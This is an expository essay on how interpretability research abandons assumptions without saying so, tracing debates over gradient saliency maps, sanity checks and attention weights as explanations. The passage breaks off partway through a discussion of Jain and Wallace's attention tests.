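# How interpretability research drops assumptions without saying so

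## What it means to drop an assumption without saying so

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its roots to work from the 1980s and earlier on what small networks could learn. They describe the present field as a response to a widening gap between what large models can do and our understanding of how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a network's behaviour.

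Every interpretability method assumes something about where in the network the explanation lies. Four of these assumptions have each supported years of work: that gradients show what a model used, that attention weights explain its outputs, that each neuron has a single meaning, and that a network's activations are sums of a few learned features. Researchers have since questioned all four, and some debated them publicly or announced that they had changed their minds. Others may have dropped an assumption without saying so, but that has to be checked case by case, which requires defining some terms first.

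### Networks, methods and what they presume

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a picture, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel; for a text, it holds numbers that stand for each word or word fragment. The list passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors on examples. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list, read after the nonlinear function. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have layers that mix information between positions in the text. An attention weight is the share that one position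 contributes to the mix.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than opacity. A full printout of a large model's activations would explain nothing to anybody. An interpretability method therefore takes a trained network, together with one input or a whole dataset, and produces something small enough for a person to read, such as a heat map over a picture or a label for a neuron. To produce that summary, researchers have to decide what to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the variables that matter in a network's computation to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit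 because they cannot simply see them. Assumptions enter when researchers posit these variables.

A two-input model shows how easily this happens. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) works through a linear model whose gradients are 1.05 for the first input and 10 for the second, which amounts to

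C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂

Suppose that x₁ is 1,000 and x₂ is 10, so the output is 1,150. The gradient for x₂ is almost ten times that for x₁, so x₂ ranks first by gradient. But x₁ ranks first by contribution to the output, with 1,050 against 100. Both rankings are correct, because the gradients measure the effect of a small change in each input from its current value, while the products of gradient and input measure how much each input contributed to the total.

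A basic saliency map uses the gradient to score the supposed importance of each pixel in a picture. Anyone who reads its bright pixels as the ones that mattered has assumed that sensitivity equals importance, even if they never wrote the assumption down. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the two "sensitivity" and "saliency". *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) requires an attribution, unlike a gradient, to be complete, which means its scores should add up to roughly the output. Here the products of gradient and input, 1,050 and 100, pass that test, and the gradients, 1.05 and 10, do not. The products also rest on an assumption, since they measure each input against zero, and whether zero means "absent" depends on how someone encoded the picture.

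Ordinary use does not expose a presumption of this kind. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), attention-based explanations looked plausible under the standard tools, and their premises failed only when the experimenters added diagnostic controls. Readers also get little warning. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them in passing. A larger audit of thirty papers also found no such section, but it deserves less weight than its size suggests because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, where such a section would not appear. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts. However, it used a single coder and a sample that Lin and Liu picked by hand, so it can show that the gap exists in prominent work but not how common it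 is.

### Four kinds of event

Lin and Liu think the same sequence recurs across the field. Researchers adopt causal language but leave the assumptions implicit, a later paper diagnoses a specific failure, and the field then treats the correction as a technical hazard to watch for. This account groups together events that are worth distinguishing.

A refutation by critics is a published test that the assumption fails. Lin and Liu's main example concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that represent another network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the entries in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. This is evidence against the assumption that SAEs recover the model's one true set of features, but it doesn't by itself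 show what people who use SAEs now believe. Critics and users can also be the same people. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that critique, had co-written a paper the year before on transcoders, a close relative of SAEs.

Researchers make a stated retreat when they publish a statement that they no longer hold an assumption behind a method they used or invented. The retreat can be partial. They make an unstated retreat when they change their methods in a way that makes sense only if they have given up the assumption, but publish no statement saying so.

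Researchers can change what they study without changing what they believe, and such a change is the event most easily mistaken for dropping an assumption without saying so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, links the turn towards attention to the rise of transformer models. A researcher who stopped drawing saliency maps for image classifiers and began to plot attention in language models may have thought as well of saliency maps as before. Barez and colleagues also describe groups that want immediate ways to steer or monitor models and do not require a complete account of the mechanism. A researcher could join such a group because of impatience, funding or a new job.

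When a line of papers stops appearing, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the researchers dropped an assumption or changed interests. The test is whether someone who still believed the assumption would have had a reason to make the change. Someone who believes each neuron has a single meaning has every reason to try a newer model, but much less reason to build a tool that takes a lot of resources and breaks activations into something other than neurons.

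### Signs in the published record

Researchers' citations don't show what they believe, so evidence that they have dropped an assumption has to come from changes in what they publish. Five changes can suggest this, but each can also happen when no assumption has been dropped.

The most visible sign of a dropped assumption is a new unit of analysis. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons stood for attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many researchers now look for features in directions spread across many neurons. They do so because of the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Such a change often means that researchers have lost confidence in the old unit, but it doesn't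 have to. The paper also argues that mechanisms have several levels, none of them uniquely correct. Researchers can therefore move to a new unit without rejecting the old one, just as a biologist can turn from organs to cells and still believe in organs.

When researchers adopt a new evaluation metric, they may no longer trust what the old one measured. Barez and colleagues complain that people in the field often validate methods by intuitive plausibility. A group that stops judging explanations by eye and starts intervening on the network may have concluded that plausibility is weak evidence, or it may just have acquired better tools. A paper's wording can hide the change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match, but a paper can use "faithfulness"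 for either. Causal tests still require assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that predictive methods such as probes and causal methods such as ablation (removing a part to see what changes) can both fail to single out one explanation, for different reasons.

New baselines, the simpler methods that a proposed method has to beat, can also be a sign of a dropped assumption. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found many settings where SAEs had seemed to help detect properties of a text but didn't once the comparison included stronger baselines. When a method's own users start to insist on such comparisons, they may be doubting what they once took for granted, though fields also adopt stronger baselines simply as they mature. Losing to a baseline is also mainly evidence about usefulness, since an SAE's dictionary of features could describe the activations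 correctly and still do worse on a task than a simpler classifier.

A renamed method is the weakest of the five signs. Linear probing means training a simple classifier on activations to see whether it can detect a chosen property. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it now counts as mechanistic despite its different background. Barez and colleagues explain that the label "mechanistic interpretability" spread as separate research communities converged, so a new name may reflect only contact between researchers. Sometimes the method changes too. By their criteria, a probe becomes mechanistic when researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model, which is a different experiment that tests a different claim.

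The remaining case is a narrower claim, where "attention explains the output" becomes "attention is one source of evidence about it". *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), a study of models that rank search results, still analyses attention patterns. It notes the criticism that these patterns can be unrelated to predictions, adds that others dispute this, and says researchers now handle the problem by combining attention with other methods. Because the paper gives this reason, it narrows the claim openly, and only slightly. If it had narrowed the claim without mentioning the dispute, the change would have been unstated, though even then a cautious reviewer might have prompted it.

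The case that researchers dropped an assumption without saying so is much stronger when several signs appear in their work soon after a published refutation than when only one does. Some findings would count against it. The researchers may never have held the assumption, in which case the original paper will usually contain a caveat that later readers forgot. They may have changed methods before the refutation appeared, or they may still use the old method for the old purpose in other papers. They may also have explained the change somewhere less visible than a paper, such as a blog post or a talk. This last possibility matters most, because a single overlooked paragraph acknowledging the change can disprove the claim that they said nothing.

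### Hard core and protective belt

Scientists do not drop an idea as soon as it fails a test. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gave the standard philosophical account of why. A research programme has a hard core of claims that its members decide not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos imagined a Newtonian astronomer who finds a planet slightly off its predicted path. The astronomer keeps the law of gravitation and concludes that an unseen smaller planet is pulling on the first one. When telescopes fail to find the smaller planet, the astronomer decides that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos thought this tenacity could be rational as long as the adjustments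 kept predicting new things and some of those predictions came true.

In that story the astronomer says at each step which hypothesis has gone. Lakatos knew that real science is less tidy. Many premises are "not written out", so that the target of a refutation is "shaped while the arrow is already in the air". The same paper gives the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless and gave it up, as many others did. Nobody had thought to state the assumption that failed, which was that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school found a way around this limitation half a century later. Lakatos concluded that scientists may shelve a programme that nobody has eliminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's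 *Imre Lakatos* likewise stresses that a programme in decline can recover.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) already applies this scheme to a neighbouring field, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In interpretability, it is hard to decide what the core is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify an implicit conjecture, which they name the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. If that is the core, then gradients, attention weights, neurons and dictionaries all belong to the belt, and researchers can swap one for another without leaving the programme. If the programme is defined more narrowly, as explaining networks neuron by neuron, the same swap abandons it. Williams and colleagues point to an assumption in between, that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Many researchers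 hold it, so when an SAE's features split into finer ones at larger dictionary sizes, they treat the SAE as needing repair. The splitting could equally be evidence against there being one true decomposition.

Lakatos did not object to changing the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around a theory, and there is no reason to object here. The problem with changing it silently is that a reader who relied on the old hypothesis may not be able to find out that the researchers who proposed it no longer rely on it.

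### Five questions for each assumption

The same questions apply to gradients, attention weights, neurons and dictionaries.

1. What did the method's users assume, and where did anyone write it down? A sentence in a founding paper is the best evidence. A caveat in the same place can show that later users assumed more than the inventors did.
2. What test did the assumption meet? Some tests bear on the assumption itself, others on one way of implementing it, or only on whether the method is useful.
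3. What replaced it? The replacement may do without the old assumption or carry it along under another name.
4. What did its users say about the change? Critics' statements do not settle this, unless the critics were users too.
5. Who still relies on it? Specialists can leave a method long before anybody else does. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, warn that saliency methods and their relatives are not enough on their own where safety requires an account of the internal computation, and in the same passage describe them as widely used for explanation and debugging.

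## Saliency maps and the assumption that gradients show what a model used

Gradient-based saliency maps date from the years when convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, were taking over image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score that a classifier gives to a class such as "dog". They started from a linear model, whose score is

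S(I) = w · I + b

Simonyan and colleagues started with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, and took the size of each weight as the importance of the matching pixel. They acknowledged that this reasoning does not carry over directly to a deep network, because its score is far from linear. Close to any one picture, however, a linear function approximates the score, and the function's weights are the gradient of the score at that picture. Their saliency map shows the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value among the three channels for a colour picture.

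Simonyan and colleagues stated the approximation explicitly from the start, but they took for granted that sensitivity equals importance. This can fail even in a linear model, as in the two-input example. They also expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to find objects. They treated the top 5% of pixels as part of the object and the bottom 30% as background, used a colour-based program to assign the rest, and drew a box around the result. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. The result is respectable for a network trained only on labels, and shows that gradients carry information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier used, because a classifier can recognise a boat by the water around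 it.

### What the successors changed

Raw gradient maps look speckled, and they can miss inputs that plainly matter. Later methods tried to fix one or both of these problems.

Gradient times input scores each pixel by multiplying its value by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, as in the two-input example. In a network built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and without constant terms, these products add up exactly to the class score. Gupta and Arora (2019) prove this in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor λ scales its output by the same factor, so f(λx) = λf(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x · ∇f(x) = f(x).

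Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the speckle in saliency maps came from gradients that fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to people. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the same picture. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

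Ordinary backpropagation works backwards from the class score through the layers, and at each ReLU it passes a signal on only if that unit was active. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal at each ReLU. This gives sharp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network still has a rough spatial layout in the form of a stack of small grids, A¹, A² and so on. It averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

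ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The map is coarse, so a variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

Integrated gradients addresses a flaw called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and x gets no credit, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Multiplying by the input does not help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Integrated gradients instead collects the gradient along the straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for an absent input, to the actual input x:

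IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output changed. The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

The choice of baseline affects the scores. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black baseline, which means that a black pixel always scores zero. They justified the method with axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that separated the explanation's faults from those of the model or the altered data. The axioms still leave a choice between methods. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik, a rival method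 from economics, splits it equally. They conceded that the choice between the two is "somewhat subjective".

Smilkov and colleagues instead judged maps by eye. They wrote that there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation" and followed earlier papers in checking whether the highlights fell on the object. They also checked whether the map for "monkey" picked out the monkey in a picture of a monkey and a spoon. On a random sample of 200 pictures, they found SmoothGrad more coherent than plain or integrated gradients. The paper gives two caveats that later readers could easily forget. The speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide it, and multiplying a map by the picture can produce edges that come from the picture alone.

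### The randomisation tests of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to test the maps without knowing the correct one. If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer is random, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The second test shuffles the labels of the training set and trains a network on them until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its saliency maps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

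They ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and ran both tests on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing. They compared maps by the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, by a measure of structural similarity called SSIM, and by the similarity of the edges in the maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the absolute values still correlated strongly with the original, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph.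 The label test gave much the same results. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation maps changed a little but still highlighted most of the digit, even for a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

Whether a method passed depended partly on the similarity measure. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps on Inception v3 scored near the top of the similarity scale, as did those of the two failing methods, although Grad-CAM counts as passing overall.

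Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained model. Several of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may therefore mistake it for the classifier's reason. The researchers traced the resemblance to two causes. First, methods that multiply by the input reproduce the input, because a picture looks much the same whichever set of random numbers it is multiplied by. Second, convolution can produce edges. They showed that in a network with a single convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the filter has learned.

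The paper concludes that methods that fail its tests cannot help with tasks that depend on the model or its data, such as debugging. It also describes itself as a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". It most clearly refuted the assumption that a map can be trusted because it looks right. Plain gradients passed, but this shows only that they respond to the model. A method can do that and still assign importance to the wrong pixels, as the saturation example shows.

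### Replies and doubts about the tests

A workshop version of the paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made a broader claim than the full paper, that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Before the full paper came out, Sundararajan and Taly, inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a 2018 note about the workshop version. They blamed two choices in the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero whatever the network does, which raises the correlation between any two maps. The comparison also ignored whether scores were positive or negative.

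When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which they showed is roughly what one gets by multiplying the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they restored the signs, it fell to zero. In this exchange, at least, both sides put their changes on record. Sundararajan and Taly withdrew nothing about integrated gradients, but they agreed that people look at pictures, not correlations, and that ways of displaying the scores needed more work. The full paper by Adebayo's group reports results with and without signs and limits its strongest claim to "some" methods. The workshop version carries a note that the newer paper addresses the objections.

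Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raised a different objection, arguing that the choice of task confounded the tests. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random convolutional network already responds to strokes and edges, so its map will highlight the digit, as will the correct map for a trained network. The two maps agree because of the picture, whether or not the method is sound.

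They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, highlighted the relevant object, and did as well as plain gradients on these tasks.

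This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the map could still look the same whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it, but concluded that the tests, even when carried out carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad. Their evidence that the maps differ consists mainly of example pictures, so it also relies on visual judgment.

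Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a more mathematical case. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that shares out the score backwards from layer to layer and that does poorly in these tests. They had a method to defend, but their arguments do not depend on that. The first concerns noise. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

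(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so a method that returned pure noise would get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the model. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

The second argument is that a correct map should stay partly the same when some layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, its upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising a single layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged in networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. There is then little reason to expect the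 map to change. This argument explains well why maps survive when experimenters randomise only the top of the network. It does not explain the last stage of the 2018 test, in which no trained layers remained and the guided backpropagation maps still had not changed.

Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by occlusion, covering parts of a picture and checking whether the score fell as the map predicted. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The two kinds of test rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, and it would help to know which is more reliable.

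Occlusion tests also have problems. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied several of them to four saliency methods and an edge detector, using one small network and 10,000 test pictures. Removing the most important pixels first should rank the methods in the same order as removing the least important first, but the rankings were reversed. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best, although it does not use the network at all. Rankings also varied from picture to picture. On a scale where 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking and 0 means that they agree no more than chance, the highest figure was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues warned that results from one network cannot show that the metrics are unreliable in general. The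 results do show that a good occlusion score is not enough reason to trust a method that failed the randomisation tests.

Satisfying axioms doesn't show that a saliency method is reliable either, since Tomsett and colleagues point out that giving every pixel the same score can satisfy several of them. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) sees this as part of a pattern in which a method first appears in a simple setting, better tests expose its limits, and further tests contradict one another. Chaszczewicz concludes that no saliency method is reliable independently of the task. That seems right, and it is a narrower claim than the one people usually remember from 2018, that saliency maps do not work.

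### From refutation to routine check

Some researchers responded by repairing the methods. Gupta and Arora kept gradient times input but computed a map for every label and compared the maps pixel by pixel. In the chosen label's map, they blanked any pixel that supported that label but supported another more strongly, and any pixel that counted against that label but counted against another more strongly.

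The repaired method passes the test, but this provides little evidence that the surviving pixels are the ones the model used. The method's rule almost guarantees a blank map for a random network. In a random network with k labels, each label is equally likely to win a given pixel, so the chosen label keeps about one pixel in k. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, about 99.9% of the map disappears. Gupta and Arora point this out, and they give a separate argument for why a trained network's map keeps much of its content.

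The test has since become standard in papers that propose new methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps made by hiding parts of the picture pass it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. By 2025 the software toolkit Quantus could run the weight test in three modes, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used it to show that its maps for a bee and a fly changed when the weights were randomized.

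Passing the randomisation test can also lead researchers to claim too much. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) apply the test to a new image classifier in a short subsection of *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. The correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 after randomisation, which they took to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a meaningless map would have scored even lower, by the argument about noise. The network's design gives them a better reason to trust the maps, because its output is by construction a sum of contributions from separate patches of the picture. The paper also uses Grad-CAM as a baseline, which scored 0.49 on ImageNet in a test that restores the most important regions first, against 0.57 for the new method.

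Reviews and textbooks record the dispute unevenly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats the finding that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model, and describes the randomisation tests without mentioning the replies of 2021 and 2022. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents SmoothGrad maps as "more aligned with human expectations and more interpretable", which is how SmoothGrad's inventors judged them in 2017.

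### Who changed their minds

Been Kim, who co-wrote both the SmoothGrad paper and the randomisation tests, changed position most clearly. The first paper judged maps by eye because there was no better method, and the second warned that relying on visual inspection alone can mislead. This retreat was explicit but partial, because it concerned how to evaluate maps and did not withdraw SmoothGrad. The defenders of integrated gradients and LRP gave up neither method. Guided backpropagation came from a paper mainly about a simpler design for convolutional networks, so silence from its inventors would reveal little about what they believed.

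Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that "interpretation" and "explanation" once usually meant saliency methods and now more often refer to mechanistic work, which studies the inside of the network. They link the change to large models trained on unlabelled data. The natural question about an image classifier is why it gave a particular label, but when a language model can do thousands of tasks, researchers want to know what it has learned and what procedures it follows. A heat map over the input doesn't show either. Davies and Khakzar treat saliency and mechanistic work as complementary.

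Someone who still trusted gradients would have had good reason to move to internal representations, so the move does not count as dropping the assumption without saying so. Kim led the work on concept activation vectors in 2017, the year before the randomisation tests appeared, which also supports this reading. These vectors are directions in a network's activations that stand for a concept such as "striped". The method uses gradients to measure how the class score changes along such a direction, so it still relied on them when it was applied to internal representations.

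### Gradients inside the network

Gradients are now a common tool for tracing circuits, the sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. To find out whether a part matters, researchers can replace its activation a with the value a′ that it takes on a different input and see how the output S changes. Doing this for every part of a large language model takes a separate run for each one. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

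change in S ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂S/∂a

Apart from its sign, this formula is gradient times input with an internal activation in place of the pixel and a′ in place of zero. It also has the same flaw. If a part with activation 2 feeds the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), replacing the 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the formula predicts no change. Researchers have applied the same remedies too, either averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, or using the propagation rules of LRP.

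The main difference from saliency maps is that researchers can now test the estimate against a definite result. They can make the actual replacement for the highest-scoring parts and compare the result with the prediction. They can also replace a sample of low-scoring parts to look for ones that saturation has hidden. With saliency maps, researchers never agreed on a replacement value for a pixel, and blacking out part of a photograph produces a picture unlike anything the network saw in training.

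Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method avoids the approximation in another way. It replaces some of the model's components with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate them, and fixes the attention weights at the values they took on the text being studied. The direct connections between features are then linear, so gradients give their contributions exactly, as in the linear model that Simonyan and colleagues started from. These contributions are exact for the substitute model, and how well they describe the original model depends on how closely the transcoders and fixed attention match its computation.

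## Attention weights as explanations of a model's output

Researchers read attention weights as explanations of a model's output long before circuit tracing, which takes the weights as given. The weights seemed a more direct record of what mattered than saliency maps, because the network uses the weights to produce its output, while researchers compute saliency maps afterward.

Attention began as a fix for translation systems that encoded each source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for every source word and had the network compute a new mix of those vectors for each word of the translation. Their English-to-French model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable system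 without attention.

### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

Transformers compute three vectors for each position in a text, by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. The query and key vectors determine how strongly two positions connect, and the value vector is what a position passes on. For a receiving position with query q, the computation has three steps:

1. Score every position j by the dot product of q with its key: eⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key.
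2. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ).
3. Add up the value vectors in those proportions: o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the scores with a small network and used one vector as both key and value, but their last two steps were the same. A transformer layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results.

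A heat map of the weights shows α and leaves out v. Take a text of two words with weights α and 1 − α, and suppose that both value vectors equal v. Then

o = αv + (1 − α)v = v

If two words have the same value, attention weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same output as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The weights therefore cannot show which word mattered, although a heat map would show one word much brighter than the other. Weights can also mislead when the values differ. If the first word has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the second contributes 0.5 to the sum and the first only 0.09, even though the first would be brighter on the heat map.

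In a long enough text, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output even when all the value vectors differ. Changing each weight by a small amount δⱼ leaves the output unchanged if Σδⱼ = 0 and Σδⱼvⱼ = 0. If the value vectors vⱼ have length m, these conditions give m + 1 equations, so such changes exist for any text with more than m + 1 positions.

### Why the weights looked like an explanation

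Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. In one example, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the bright squares paired the words in reverse order, matching "zone" to "Area". They read the grid as showing which source positions were "considered more important" for each French word.

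In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied attention to image captioning and displayed a map over the picture for each word. They offered the maps as a way to interpret the results, including wrong captions, where a map could give some intuition about what the model had seen. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) trained an attention model on the medical records of 263,000 patients, covering 14 million visits, and called it clinically interpretable because its weights picked out influential past visits.

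Bahdanau and colleagues stated in the founding paper that the vector for each source word holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words. A large weight on the vector at "Area" is therefore not quite a large weight on the word "Area", but the heat maps omit this caveat.

Translation researchers had doubts early on. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with conventional word alignments in a system that translated well, and found a divergence they could not explain. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) called the match between attention and word alignment a "commonly held assumption" and set out to test it. Both papers concerned alignment and did not address whether the weights explain a classifier's decision.

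### Jain and Wallace's tests

When Jain and Wallace wrote *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they knew of no formal test of whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions while keeping a running summary, followed by an attention layer. They compared it with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own. The tasks were seven two-way classification tasks on texts such as film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, two sets of question-answering tasks, and SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

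Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. The average τ between attention and the leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With the simpler encoder, attention agreed much more closely with gradients, with an average τ of 0.48 to 0.84.

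They then kept the trained model and replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times often hardly changed the prediction. In one negative film review, most of the weight fell on the word "waste", and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. The median change after shuffling was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but give almost the same output (within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering). For the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Many texts had adversarial weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum possible score of 0.69. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the answer and moving the weight away from them changed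 the prediction.

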